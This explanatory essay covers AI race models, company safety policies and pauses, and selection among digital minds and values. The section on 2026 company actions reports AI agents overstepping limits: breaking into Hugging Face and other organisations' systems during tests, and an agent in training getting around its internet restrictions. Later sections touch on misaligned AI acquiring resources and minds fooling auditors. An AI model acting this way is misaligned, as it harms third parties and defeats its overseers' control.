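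Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine the effect of the number of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe is higher.

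When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Extra resources always speed up AI, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, they make the race more dangerous.

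If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals in this model should slow down too, and all of them may gain. In Gan's (2026) model, however, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slows down its rivals slow down less than it does, so risk falls much less than if the same rule applied to everyone.

In Gan's main example, three labs race from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that outperforms human experts in every scientific field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed many of the other values, so these figures are not forecasts.

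Gan's model is more useful for separating two reasons to hurry. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main example, removing the contest for the prize first would close over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the shared danger first, and for 65% on average across the two orders. Slowing down helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

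### Whether fear of disaster can stop a race

In the models, even a very large danger does not make firms stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy their systems. The catastrophe would hurt all of them, so it appears in every player's calculation and cancels out.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. If the danger rises only slightly, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If it rises moderately, either racing or restraint can be stable, and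 if it rises a lot, racing cannot be. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier.

The disagreement is largely about whether one firm can affect the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the risk to itself, and its rival can see the pause and respond. If ten firms were almost level, one firm's pause would barely change the total danger, and the argument that the catastrophe cancels out would be more plausible. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that larger numbers of firms will race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

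Information also has a different effect here than in *Racing to the Precipice*. When firms can respond to each other over time, seeing a rival's progress helps them discourage cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, they add that faster detection can at first make matters worse if each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, since each may wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem. Openness is therefore more likely to help firms that can change course than firms making a single, irreversible gamble.

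### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and the company moved resources away from planned products. This is some evidence that competitive pressure makes AI companies react quickly, but it does not show that OpenAI cut its spending on safety.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping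 alone would not help anyone if rivals continued. A company that stops alone is in the position of the careful firm with a fast rival, which earns 0 in the opening example. The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, because the company itself gave competition as a reason, but it does not establish that Anthropic went on to release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have.

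OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals did. The April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. Such a clause could lead companies to keep lowering their standards, each citing another's lower ones. It could also deter any company from lowering its standards first, as the threat of retaliation does in the repeated game. But this works only if rivals notice the threat and expect to lose by it, and the clause's existence is not evidence that they do.

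Both companies also slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

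OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

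These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, that competing companies can never slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work without a binding agreement. But they acted after their own systems had caused visible trouble, when continuing could have brought further break-ins, lawsuits and regulation. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and releases continued. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The episodes therefore show that companies will pause when danger threatens their own business, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would give up a lead for months to prevent a harm that had not yet happened.

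### When buyers reward safety

OpenAI may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because customers do not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Competition can raise safety in this way, which is an important objection to all of these models. Parents pay more for safer baby products, and car makers advertise their crash protection. A company that neglects safety in such a market may lose customers to safer competitors.

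However, customers do not always reward safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2% of its buyers took them. Competing companies provide the safety that buyers are willing to pay for, which may be less than buyers would choose with better information. And if buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, a careful company has higher costs but gains no extra sales.

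*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies can deploy AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also be too cautious about going first because waiting lets them learn from a rival's experience. A premature race is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. Waiting is attractive only if the first company's mistakes are survivable and its lead is temporary.

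Whether competition makes companies more careful depends most on who suffers when something goes wrong. A company whose coding agent deletes its customers' files will lose those customers, so it has a strong competitive reason to fix the agent. If the agent attacks someone else's servers, the victims may never have bought anything from the company, and its incentive to prevent the attack depends more on the law and its reputation. In a global catastrophe, choosing the most careful company would not protect buyers, because a careless company's system would harm them anyway. Buyers' willingness to pay for safety therefore does least to prevent the harms that matter most for the long-run future, particularly when several companies are nearly tied and each believes that moving slightly faster could win the race.

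## Selection that changes which agents and values exist

A race can change how competitors behave without changing their aims. Selection can also change who the competitors are, and therefore which aims have any power behind them, even through advantages too small for anyone to notice at the time.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose two types of agent multiply at steady but different rates. If one grows faster than the other by d a year, then after t years the ratio of its numbers to the other's has increased by a factor of

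e^(dt)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the two rates matters, so the result is the same whether both types are growing or both are shrinking.

Suppose one type starts with one member for every million of the other and has a growth advantage of 1% a year. The two types will be equal in number after about 1,380 years, because e^(0.01 × 1,380) is about a million. The first type will make up 99% of the population after only another 460 years, when it outnumbers the other by 99 to 1.

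| Yearly advantage | Years to draw level | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 18,400 |
| 1% | 1,380 | 1,840 |
| 10% | 138 | 184 |

For most of this time the change would be easy to miss. With a 1% advantage, the faster type would still make up only about 2% of the population after 1,000 years. If it began at one in a billion, it would take only about 690 years longer to become as common as the slower type. Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive* makes a similar point about firms. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year, but it is less likely to stay profitable for decades.

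The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, which it may not. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, notes that most organisms cannot be predators or parasites, because there are only so many prey and hosts. Exploiting trusting neighbours may likewise become less advantageous once few of them remain.

### Selection between agents and change within them

The calculation also assumes that offspring resemble their parents. Bostrom cites a twin study of Western women in which Roman Catholics had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. If a generation lasts 30 years, that is an advantage of about 0.6% a year. But if one in six of the Catholics' children left the Church and no outsiders joined, the advantage would disappear.

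The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two effects. In the form that *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* gives, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as hours of play a day. An individual's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The first term, the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the effect of transmission. In it, Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents, with more weight on those that leave more offspring.

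Suppose that half of a population of digital minds play for four hours a day and half never play.

| | Playful minds | Working minds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of play | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Copies each leaves | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Relative fitness | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 1.6 − 2 = −0.4. If every copy is identical to its original, the transmission term is zero and average play falls from 2 hours to 1.6. If each copy instead plays 0.4 hours more than its original, transmission adds 0.4 and the average stays at 2. A similar increase would have to happen in every generation to keep it there.

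*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes the Price equation as an identity, which is true whatever happens. The equation cannot predict the future without values for the fitnesses and the changes in transmission. It also does not imply that selection has a larger effect than transmission. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) points out that when the transmission term is much larger than the selection term, the result that selection favours is no longer stable.

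Transmission may matter a great deal for human values. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses laboratory experiments that produced many of the orderly features of culture without any selection. If those experiments are good models of real societies, transmission may shape culture more than selection does. Tomasik similarly thinks that human values still change considerably, even though evolutionary pressure on them is now fairly weak. Nobody chooses much of this drift either, and it would continue even if competition ended.

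### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two futures in which selection removes what people value while society becomes more complex. He does not predict either one. The first, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, works as follows:

1. People learn to scan a brain and run a copy of the mind on a computer, which is called uploading. They later learn to separate an upload's abilities and connect them to those of other uploads.
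2. An upload that buys arithmetic, language or decision-making from specialists gets more done than one that does everything itself.
3. Uploads that get more done multiply and gain resources until few others remain.
4. The most productive arrangements contain no conscious beings.
5. A rich and complex society could therefore have nobody in it whose welfare matters.

The first premise is a technological forecast, and Bostrom gives no date for it. Assadi's version requires only digital minds that can copy themselves and be modified to suit their tasks. Such minds might lose whatever no longer helped them, as whales lost their feet.

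Bostrom himself raises an objection to the second premise. A mathematics module may work well only with a particular language module, and both may need a particular decision-making module. A mind of roughly human size might then be the most efficient unit. He also refers to economic research on why firms exist. A firm often does better to keep some work in-house because finding, checking and paying outsiders costs money, and the same might be true of an upload. But he sees no strong reason to expect minds of human size to be the most efficient, since human minds may be the best design only for human brains.

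The third premise holds only if an inefficient upload loses something it needs. Bostrom compares uploads that keep all their abilities to people who knit their own cardigans. These knitters survived the arrival of clothing factories because their income does not depend on knitting. The premise is more plausible in a world where nobody has income to spare.

The premise about consciousness has the least support. Bostrom observes that most people do not think a corporation has a consciousness beyond that of its employees, and that nobody thinks it wrong to erase a piece of code. A society of huge networks and tiny modules might therefore contain no conscious beings. The corporation example shows that complexity does not guarantee consciousness, but it is weak evidence that intelligent work can be done without consciousness, because corporations get their intelligence from conscious employees.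 If the abilities that make a mind productive also make it conscious, the argument fails.

Bostrom argues that the evolution of consciousness is weaker evidence than it seems that consciousness is probably useful. Even if life had died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone could think about its origins, everyone who did think about them would live on the remaining planets and see a long history of success. And even if progress up to now was nearly inevitable, what helped animals with brains may not help minds that can exchange parts.

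### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds may stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living:

1. Much of the value of life lies in things that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art and friendship.
2. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.
3. In a future economy, the fittest minds may be those that do nothing but dull, repetitive work.
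4. Selection continues for long enough, and with little enough restraint, for these minds to replace the others.
5. The things that people value may therefore become rare or disappear.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, although someone who cares only about pleasure might be satisfied with workers who love their work. Assadi suggests that competition between digital minds could lead to greater joy in work or greater fear of underperforming. Either could make a mind more productive, so competition would not necessarily favor the happier workers.

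One might use the second premise to argue against the third. Animals and people often use displays that take a lot of energy or effort to show qualities that others cannot observe directly. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a large tail, and a musician may use a difficult piece to show intelligence. If future minds also need to show such qualities, art and play might survive as displays.

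Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he gives several reasons for doubt. Many of the most extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. Future minds may also have less wasteful ways to prove their abilities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect a digital mind directly. Finally, an extravagant display may not be worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

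The point about auditors is the most important of these, but it depends on minds being easy to read. If inspection remained unreliable, or clever minds learned to fool the auditors, costly displays would still be somewhat useful. Other valued behaviour may also remain useful. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep cooperating with each other because cooperation helps them succeed, but he is less sure that compassion for the powerless will last. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that competition would remove everything people value. It is more plausible if it means that no particular thing people value is guaranteed to survive.

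### Extinction and a shrinking share

The fourth premise, that working minds replace the others, could come true in more than one way. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and spend resources on activities worth doing for their own sake. He distinguishes two senses in which their rivals might outcompete them.

In one sense, the rivals gradually acquire the resources of eudaemonic agents until those agents die out. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, since more productive rivals might seize it in a coup or influence governments to pass laws that favour the rivals. However, he does not think extinction would be certain even in a war. Unlike plants and animals, intelligent agents can negotiate and form alliances, and future technology might let them commit to an alliance permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could then gain lasting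 protection within the winning coalition.

In the other sense, eudaemonic agents keep everything they have but become an ever smaller part of the world. Suppose their numbers stay constant while a rival type starts at one in a million and grows by 1% a year. After about 1,840 years, the eudaemonic agents would still have all their property but would be only 1% of the population. Property rights would not prevent this, because they only protect agents from theft of what they already own, and the faster-growing type would reach the unclaimed resources of space first.

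Bostrom considers this second outcome a disaster as well, because the rivals use resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. But eudaemonic agents can gain resources even as their share falls. If machines that feel nothing made the economy 100 times larger, eudaemonic agents with a tenth of it would have ten times as much as when they owned everything. Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents could be useful in this way. The loss therefore depends on how much eudaemonic agents control compared with what they could have had, and a later section considers how large it might be.

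### Why copying could make minds poor

Thomas Robert Malthus, an economist writing around 1800, argued that higher incomes would lead workers to have more surviving children, whose labour would push wages back down. Incomes have since risen enormously, but Bostrom thinks his argument could apply again to minds that can copy themselves.

Average income is output divided by population, so it falls whenever population grows faster than output. Human reproduction is slow because a couple can have only about one child a year, and the child needs around fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. A digital mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less.

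Even very fast economic growth would not keep up with rapid copying of digital minds. If output doubled every year while the number of minds doubled every month, after one year 4,096 times as many minds would share twice as much output. Average income would have fallen to about 1/2,000 of its starting level, and it would keep falling until it barely covered the hardware and electricity that a mind needs to run. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt.

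Settling space would only delay this. Bostrom notes that if people expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained new resources would grow with the square of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year, that rate would increase fourfold, while a population growing by 1% a year would increase more than 20,000-fold. Hanson noted in a 2009 essay that if income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms to produce it with.

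The argument does not require most minds to want many copies. Bostrom thinks that at least some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves and give up leisure, and that their copies would probably share these preferences. Fast reproduction also speeds up selection. If one type doubles every ten days and another every eleven, the faster type can go from one in a million to half the population in about six years. Once incomes had fallen to the cost of survival, a mind that spent a tenth of its time on music might be unable to pay for its computing. This would support the third premise of the outsourcing argument, which lacks that support in today's richer world.

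This conclusion has limits. Some minds could be rich even if the average income were low. For example, an early upload that owned many computers and made few copies might live comfortably if its property was secure. Bostrom also assumes that society doesn't limit reproduction. A reader commenting on *Long Views Are Competitive* argues that competition between states might prevent universal poverty. A state that limited its population would have a surplus to spend on armies or research, and could dominate states whose people were barely surviving. But the reader concedes that worlds of AI systems or uploads would follow very different rules. A surplus would be less of an advantage there if a rival could use every spare computer to run another soldier or scientist.

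### Why the present looks different

Rich people have few children and spend much of their time on things that do nothing for their survival, which may seem to conflict with the idea that selection is powerful. Bostrom attributes this to an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that evolution has not had time to fit human desires to modern conditions. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could. Most people don't, because evolution gave them a desire for sex and a love of children, which until recently were enough to make them reproduce.

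Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would evolve a stronger desire to reproduce or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might produce a similar change sooner by spreading beliefs that favour large families. He therefore attributes the rise in incomes over the last two centuries to two restraints on population growth, limited desire for children and slow human biology, either of which might disappear.

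Hanson emphasises that wealth weakens selection. Rich people can survive expensive mistakes, so they can act on false beliefs and pursue aims that do not help them or their culture survive. He calls the present the "dream time", after the Aboriginal Australian idea of a mythical era that established the laws of later life. He expects growth to slow eventually and behaviour to become better adapted again. Nearly fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, he wrote that he had noticed how weak selection had become, but had missed how much faster culture was changing from within and had given little thought to how painful a return to strong selection might be.

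Tomasik calls the present the "age of spandrels". Spandrels are by-products of evolution, and he thinks that much of modern art, science and morality has little effect on who survives. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it would make those countries more competitive. Old constitutions and religions also still shape events, even where they do not seem to offer the greatest competitive advantage.

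According to these accounts, choice and accident matter more today than they usually do. The accounts give less reason to be sure that this will end. Bostrom and Hanson can explain the present as a temporary exception to strong selection, but the evidence so far would look much the same if people had escaped it permanently. Their case depends on whether anything can stop selection from resuming.

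### Reliable copying

Selection needs variation, which future minds might be able to prevent. Assadi notes that advanced AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve their values exactly, and that someone could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Bostrom similarly says that checking each copy against its original could make accidental changes extremely rare. He also suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload gives trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse changes to its mind that it would not have approved beforehand.

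Bostrom gives two reasons why copying minds perfectly would not be enough to stop a population's values from changing. First, minds also change when they learn, adopt new ideas, add abilities or combine modules, and often nobody can foresee the result. Preventing all such change might require a society that banned experiment and self-improvement. Second, perfect copying would not remove the differences that already exist between minds. In the Price equation, it sets the transmission term to zero but leaves the selection term unchanged. If some of the original minds want to multiply as fast as possible, perfect copying will preserve that desire in their descendants.

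Making dangerous variants rarer gains only a little time, as the growth calculation shows. So reliable copying could prevent an unwanted change only if everyone began with acceptable values, or if someone could stop the exceptions from multiplying.

### Agents with foresight

Intelligent agents can also recognise selection and resist it. Tomasik argues that evolutionary pressure on values weakens once agents reason about long-term consequences. He draws partly on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2013 that anyone who cares about the future has reason to gather resources, whatever they want to use them for. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people would then expand as fast as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The covariance between kindness and growth would be zero, so selection would not make kindness more or less common. Christiano thinks selection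 would favour patience instead.

Foresight can also make the problem worse. Bostrom warns that states or groups that expect to lose may cut back on worthwhile activities before any rival overtakes them, which would quickly bring about a change that might otherwise have taken centuries. An agent that refuses to adapt keeps its values but continues to lose ground to those that do. Bostrom therefore thinks foresight helps only if agents can coordinate.

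Powerful institutions also show little sign of planning this far ahead. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson observes that returns on investment have long exceeded the rate of economic growth. A nation, firm or religion that cared about the distant future could therefore buy influence over it cheaply by saving, but few seem to do so on a large scale. He suspects that cultures have not yet found reliable ways to entrust long-term plans to groups of people, who may manage them badly or steal the money. Religions and ideologies are a partial exception, since they work hard to teach the young and win converts. Tomasik expects the balance between selfish and altruistic agents to remain roughly what it is among today's elites, although their particular values will probably change a great deal. He is wary of theoretical arguments for any dramatic shift, because it is often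 easy to construct a convincing argument for the opposite one.

### Rapid technological change

A trait can spread through a whole population only if it stays useful long enough. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only because the next war will be different. When technology changes quickly, practices that suit one period may become useless before they spread widely. This helps explain why modern societies seem to owe more to choice and imitation than to the survival of the best adapted.

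This protection can be strong. In the growth calculation, a 1% advantage increases a type's numbers relative to its rivals by only about 65% over 50 years. If a new technology then turns the advantage into an equal disadvantage, the next 50 years will undo the gain. But some traits, such as a desire to have many descendants or to gather resources, may be useful with almost any technology. Their small gains would keep adding up while more specialised traits spread and declined.

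Assadi himself replies that technological change may eventually slow or stop, which would give selection time to act on whatever technology remained. Copyable minds could let selection take effect much sooner. If they reproduced in days, selection could transform a population in a few years, so which traits were useful would have to change every few months to prevent this. That might happen if the same minds were also doing the research. The outcome would then depend on whether digital minds invented new ways of working faster than the most successful among them could multiply.

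## Whether agents with good values can keep up with their rivals

Selection works against good values only if the agents who hold them grow more slowly than their rivals. An agent with foresight might keep up by competing as hard as anyone else now and later spending its resources on what it values. This argument builds on Christiano's point that anyone who cares about the future has reason to gather resources. Tomasik notes that Carl Shulman made a similar argument in 2012 about space settlement.

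### Competing first and spending later

The argument needs four premises:

1. An agent that cares about the distant future does best by gathering resources first, whatever it wants them for.
2. It can gather them as fast as rivals with other values.
3. Its values will stay the same until it is ready to spend.
4. Nobody will take or destroy what it has gathered in the meantime.

If all four are true, good values should keep roughly the share of the world's resources that they started with.

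Suppose two agents are equally rich and each earns 4% a year on its wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 5% of its income on its values, perhaps by helping strangers, so its wealth grows at 3.8%. After 500 years the first agent is e^(0.002 × 500), or about 2.7, times as rich as the second. After 5,000 years it is about 22,000 times as rich.

If the generous agent instead postpones its spending for 500 years, it keeps up with its rival. It can then spend about 2.6 times the combined total of the yearly gifts and final wealth it would have had by giving all along. But this assumes that its values don't change during the wait. If it had a 0.2% chance each year of losing them, it would have only a 37% chance of still holding them after 500 years. On average, that risk would slow the growth of the wealth available for its original aims as much as the yearly spending did.

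The plan also works only for values that can be acted on later. Someone who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today cannot wait 500 years to do it.

History seems to count against the idea that agents with good values can keep up, because groups that sought power have often beaten more compassionate ones. According to Tomasik, Christiano explained this by saying that evolved creatures mostly pursue short-term strategies. Those who want to help others do so right away, while those who want power accumulate it. Christiano also pointed out that people cannot copy their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. He expected both problems to disappear for machines that plan far ahead and design their own successors.

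### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) returns to the second premise. He assumes that a group of humans could copy the strategies of a misaligned AI of similar size and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence" over the long-run future. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Christiano includes this condition because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

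He illustrates the assumption with an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99% in 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, by symmetry each should expect as much influence as the AI, so humans together should expect 99% of the total influence.

This argument shows how humans might keep a large share of resources, but not how they would get one. A commenter on Christiano's essay was unsure how they would, because in the cases that usually worry people, developers fail to solve alignment and misaligned systems acquire most of the resources. Copying a rival's strategy is also easier for a majority. For example, anyone can favour partners who share their values, but this helps more when there are many such partners.

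Whether human values can compete is a separate question from whether human workers can. Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive for almost every task, but people could still have AI systems earn money and fight on their behalf, then spend the proceeds as they liked. He finds this a strange picture of the future.

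Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers misalignment the most important. If every highly capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paper clips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paper clips. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a working approximation. Carlsmith is less comfortable with it, even leaving misalignment aside.

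### Rivals that value growth for its own sake

Carlsmith's main example is a rival that values growth and consumption for their own sake. He compares this rival to a leopard and calls its values locust-like. An agent that wants paper clips would rather not waste a galaxy it could turn into paper clips. A locust-like agent has no such reason to hold back, and in Carlsmith's example it burns a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to use galaxies for something else cannot copy this without destroying what it is competing for.

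Carlsmith imagines that if settlers also needed large arsenals to protect themselves, such an agent would happily keep building weapons, so it would have no more interest in arms control than in an agreement to stop burning galaxies.

Shulman replied that agents with good values can copy even this behaviour for most of the race. Burning resources for speed helps only while there is unclaimed territory to reach. Early on, a well-meaning civilisation would also burn resources whenever doing so increased the total resources it could eventually turn into worthwhile lives. As the reachable universe filled up, the gain from extra speed would shrink, and there would be no reason to burn the last galaxies.

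He also argued that good values would add very little weight to a spacecraft. A probe that can copy itself needs an enormous amount of technical and astronomical information. Instructions to create happy lives at the end of the journey might increase that amount by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the probe would fall behind a rival by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days' travel, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

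Shulman's figures are illustrative guesses about the slowdown from carrying instructions, not the slowdown from refusing to burn a galaxy. The 1% gain in Carlsmith's example is ten billion times larger than Shulman's slowdown. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much speed anyone could gain by burning resources, and for how long doing so would be worthwhile.

Locust-like agents may also never appear. When a questioner suggested that failures of the assumption could hurt bad agents as well as good ones, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose whichever rival would do the most damage. Real competition might never produce that rival. Bad agents may have scruples or weaknesses of their own, and there may be no single scale of competitiveness. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, the problem could arise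 without anyone designing a fully locust-like agent. Agents that come to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and selection could then gradually strengthen the tendency.

### Why the physics of space settlement matters

A small difference in speed can decide who gets most of the universe if the race is long enough. Suppose one wave of settlers leaves at 0.98 of the speed of light, and a rival leaves the same place a million years later at 0.99. If the expansion of the universe is ignored, the faster wave catches up after

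head start × slower speed / difference in speed = 1 million × 0.98 / 0.01 = 98 million years.

Both waves are then about 97 million light years from home, and the faster one reaches everything beyond that point first. If the reachable region had a radius of 5 billion light years, the slower settlers would reach less than a hundred-thousandth of its volume first. With Shulman's one-in-a-trillion slowdown, by contrast, a one-year head start would last about a trillion years.

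Distant galaxies are moving away, and beyond some distance no probe can ever catch them. Shulman put this limit at a few billion light years. He accepted that if there were no limit, even the slightest speed penalty would eventually leave the slower side with almost nothing. The limit means that a tiny penalty hardly matters, but the slower side would still lose a great deal with a 1% penalty because the faster wave would overtake it so early.

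The speed of light limits how much a locust-like rival could gain by burning more resources to travel faster. Settlers already travelling at 99% of light speed can never go more than about 1% faster, and reaching even 99.9% would take about 3.5 times as much energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. If travel takes so little energy, an agent could get close to the maximum speed without burning much, and a rival would gain little by burning whole galaxies. However, the calculation covers only acceleration. Slowing down on arrival and building the next generation of probes could take far more time and fuel.

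Starting early could matter as much as travelling fast. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worries that a race to launch probes would put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. A civilisation that had no rivals, or had an agreement with them, could wait a thousand years and lose very little, because nearly all the galaxies it can reach now would still be within reach. But if a rival with no such agreement left at once from the same place and at the same speed, it would get to every one of those galaxies first, and the civilisation that waited could lose a great deal.

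### Whether settlers could hold what they reach

Reaching a galaxy first is useful only if the settlers can keep it. If attack is easier than defence, they may have to spend most of their resources on weapons, or lose everything to a rival that does. If defence is much easier, the slower wave in the example could keep its 97 million light years permanently, even though the faster one claimed everything outside.

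MacAskill and Moorhouse give some reasons to expect defence to win. Attacks across great distances would take a lot of resources, and distant settlements would have less to fight over because trade and communication between them would be slow. Defenders could also surround a star system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything that flew into it at close to the speed of light. An attacker could slow down to survive the dust, but this would give the defenders more time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard discussion of the question, and they note that popular fiction usually suggests that attackers would win.

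The same commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%. On that view, letting locust-like agents spread unrestricted would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that the loss is almost total if attackers have the advantage and almost zero if defenders do. The assumption of almost zero loss looks too optimistic, because defence would also protect any territory the locust-like agents had claimed first. If they had claimed a tenth of all territory, the expected loss would rise to 28%.

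Carlsmith is not convinced by the confident claims he often hears about war in space, though he says he is not an expert on the physics and does not claim that attackers would win. The commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be weak, or while this was uncertain. The commenter considers vacuum decay a comparable danger. This is a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, and defence would do nothing against it. If an agent with few resources could set it off, people might need to police every settlement, even those that could defend themselves against invasion.

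### Scruples, dependants and threats

The other failures on Carlsmith's list could matter on Earth long before anyone settles another star. For example, good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to countries during very rapid economic growth. A country that protects its environment, or gives digital minds legal rights, might grow more slowly than one that does neither. The least conscientious countries would then gain power, and others might lower their standards to keep up.

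An agent willing to break any rule for a good result could still be at a disadvantage, because some strategies cause the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose the most productive digital workers are those that suffer. A rival that cares only about paper clips can employ a trillion of them without hesitation. An agent that wants to prevent suffering would have to weigh their suffering against the good it hoped to do with the profits, and might reasonably decide that winning was not worth it.

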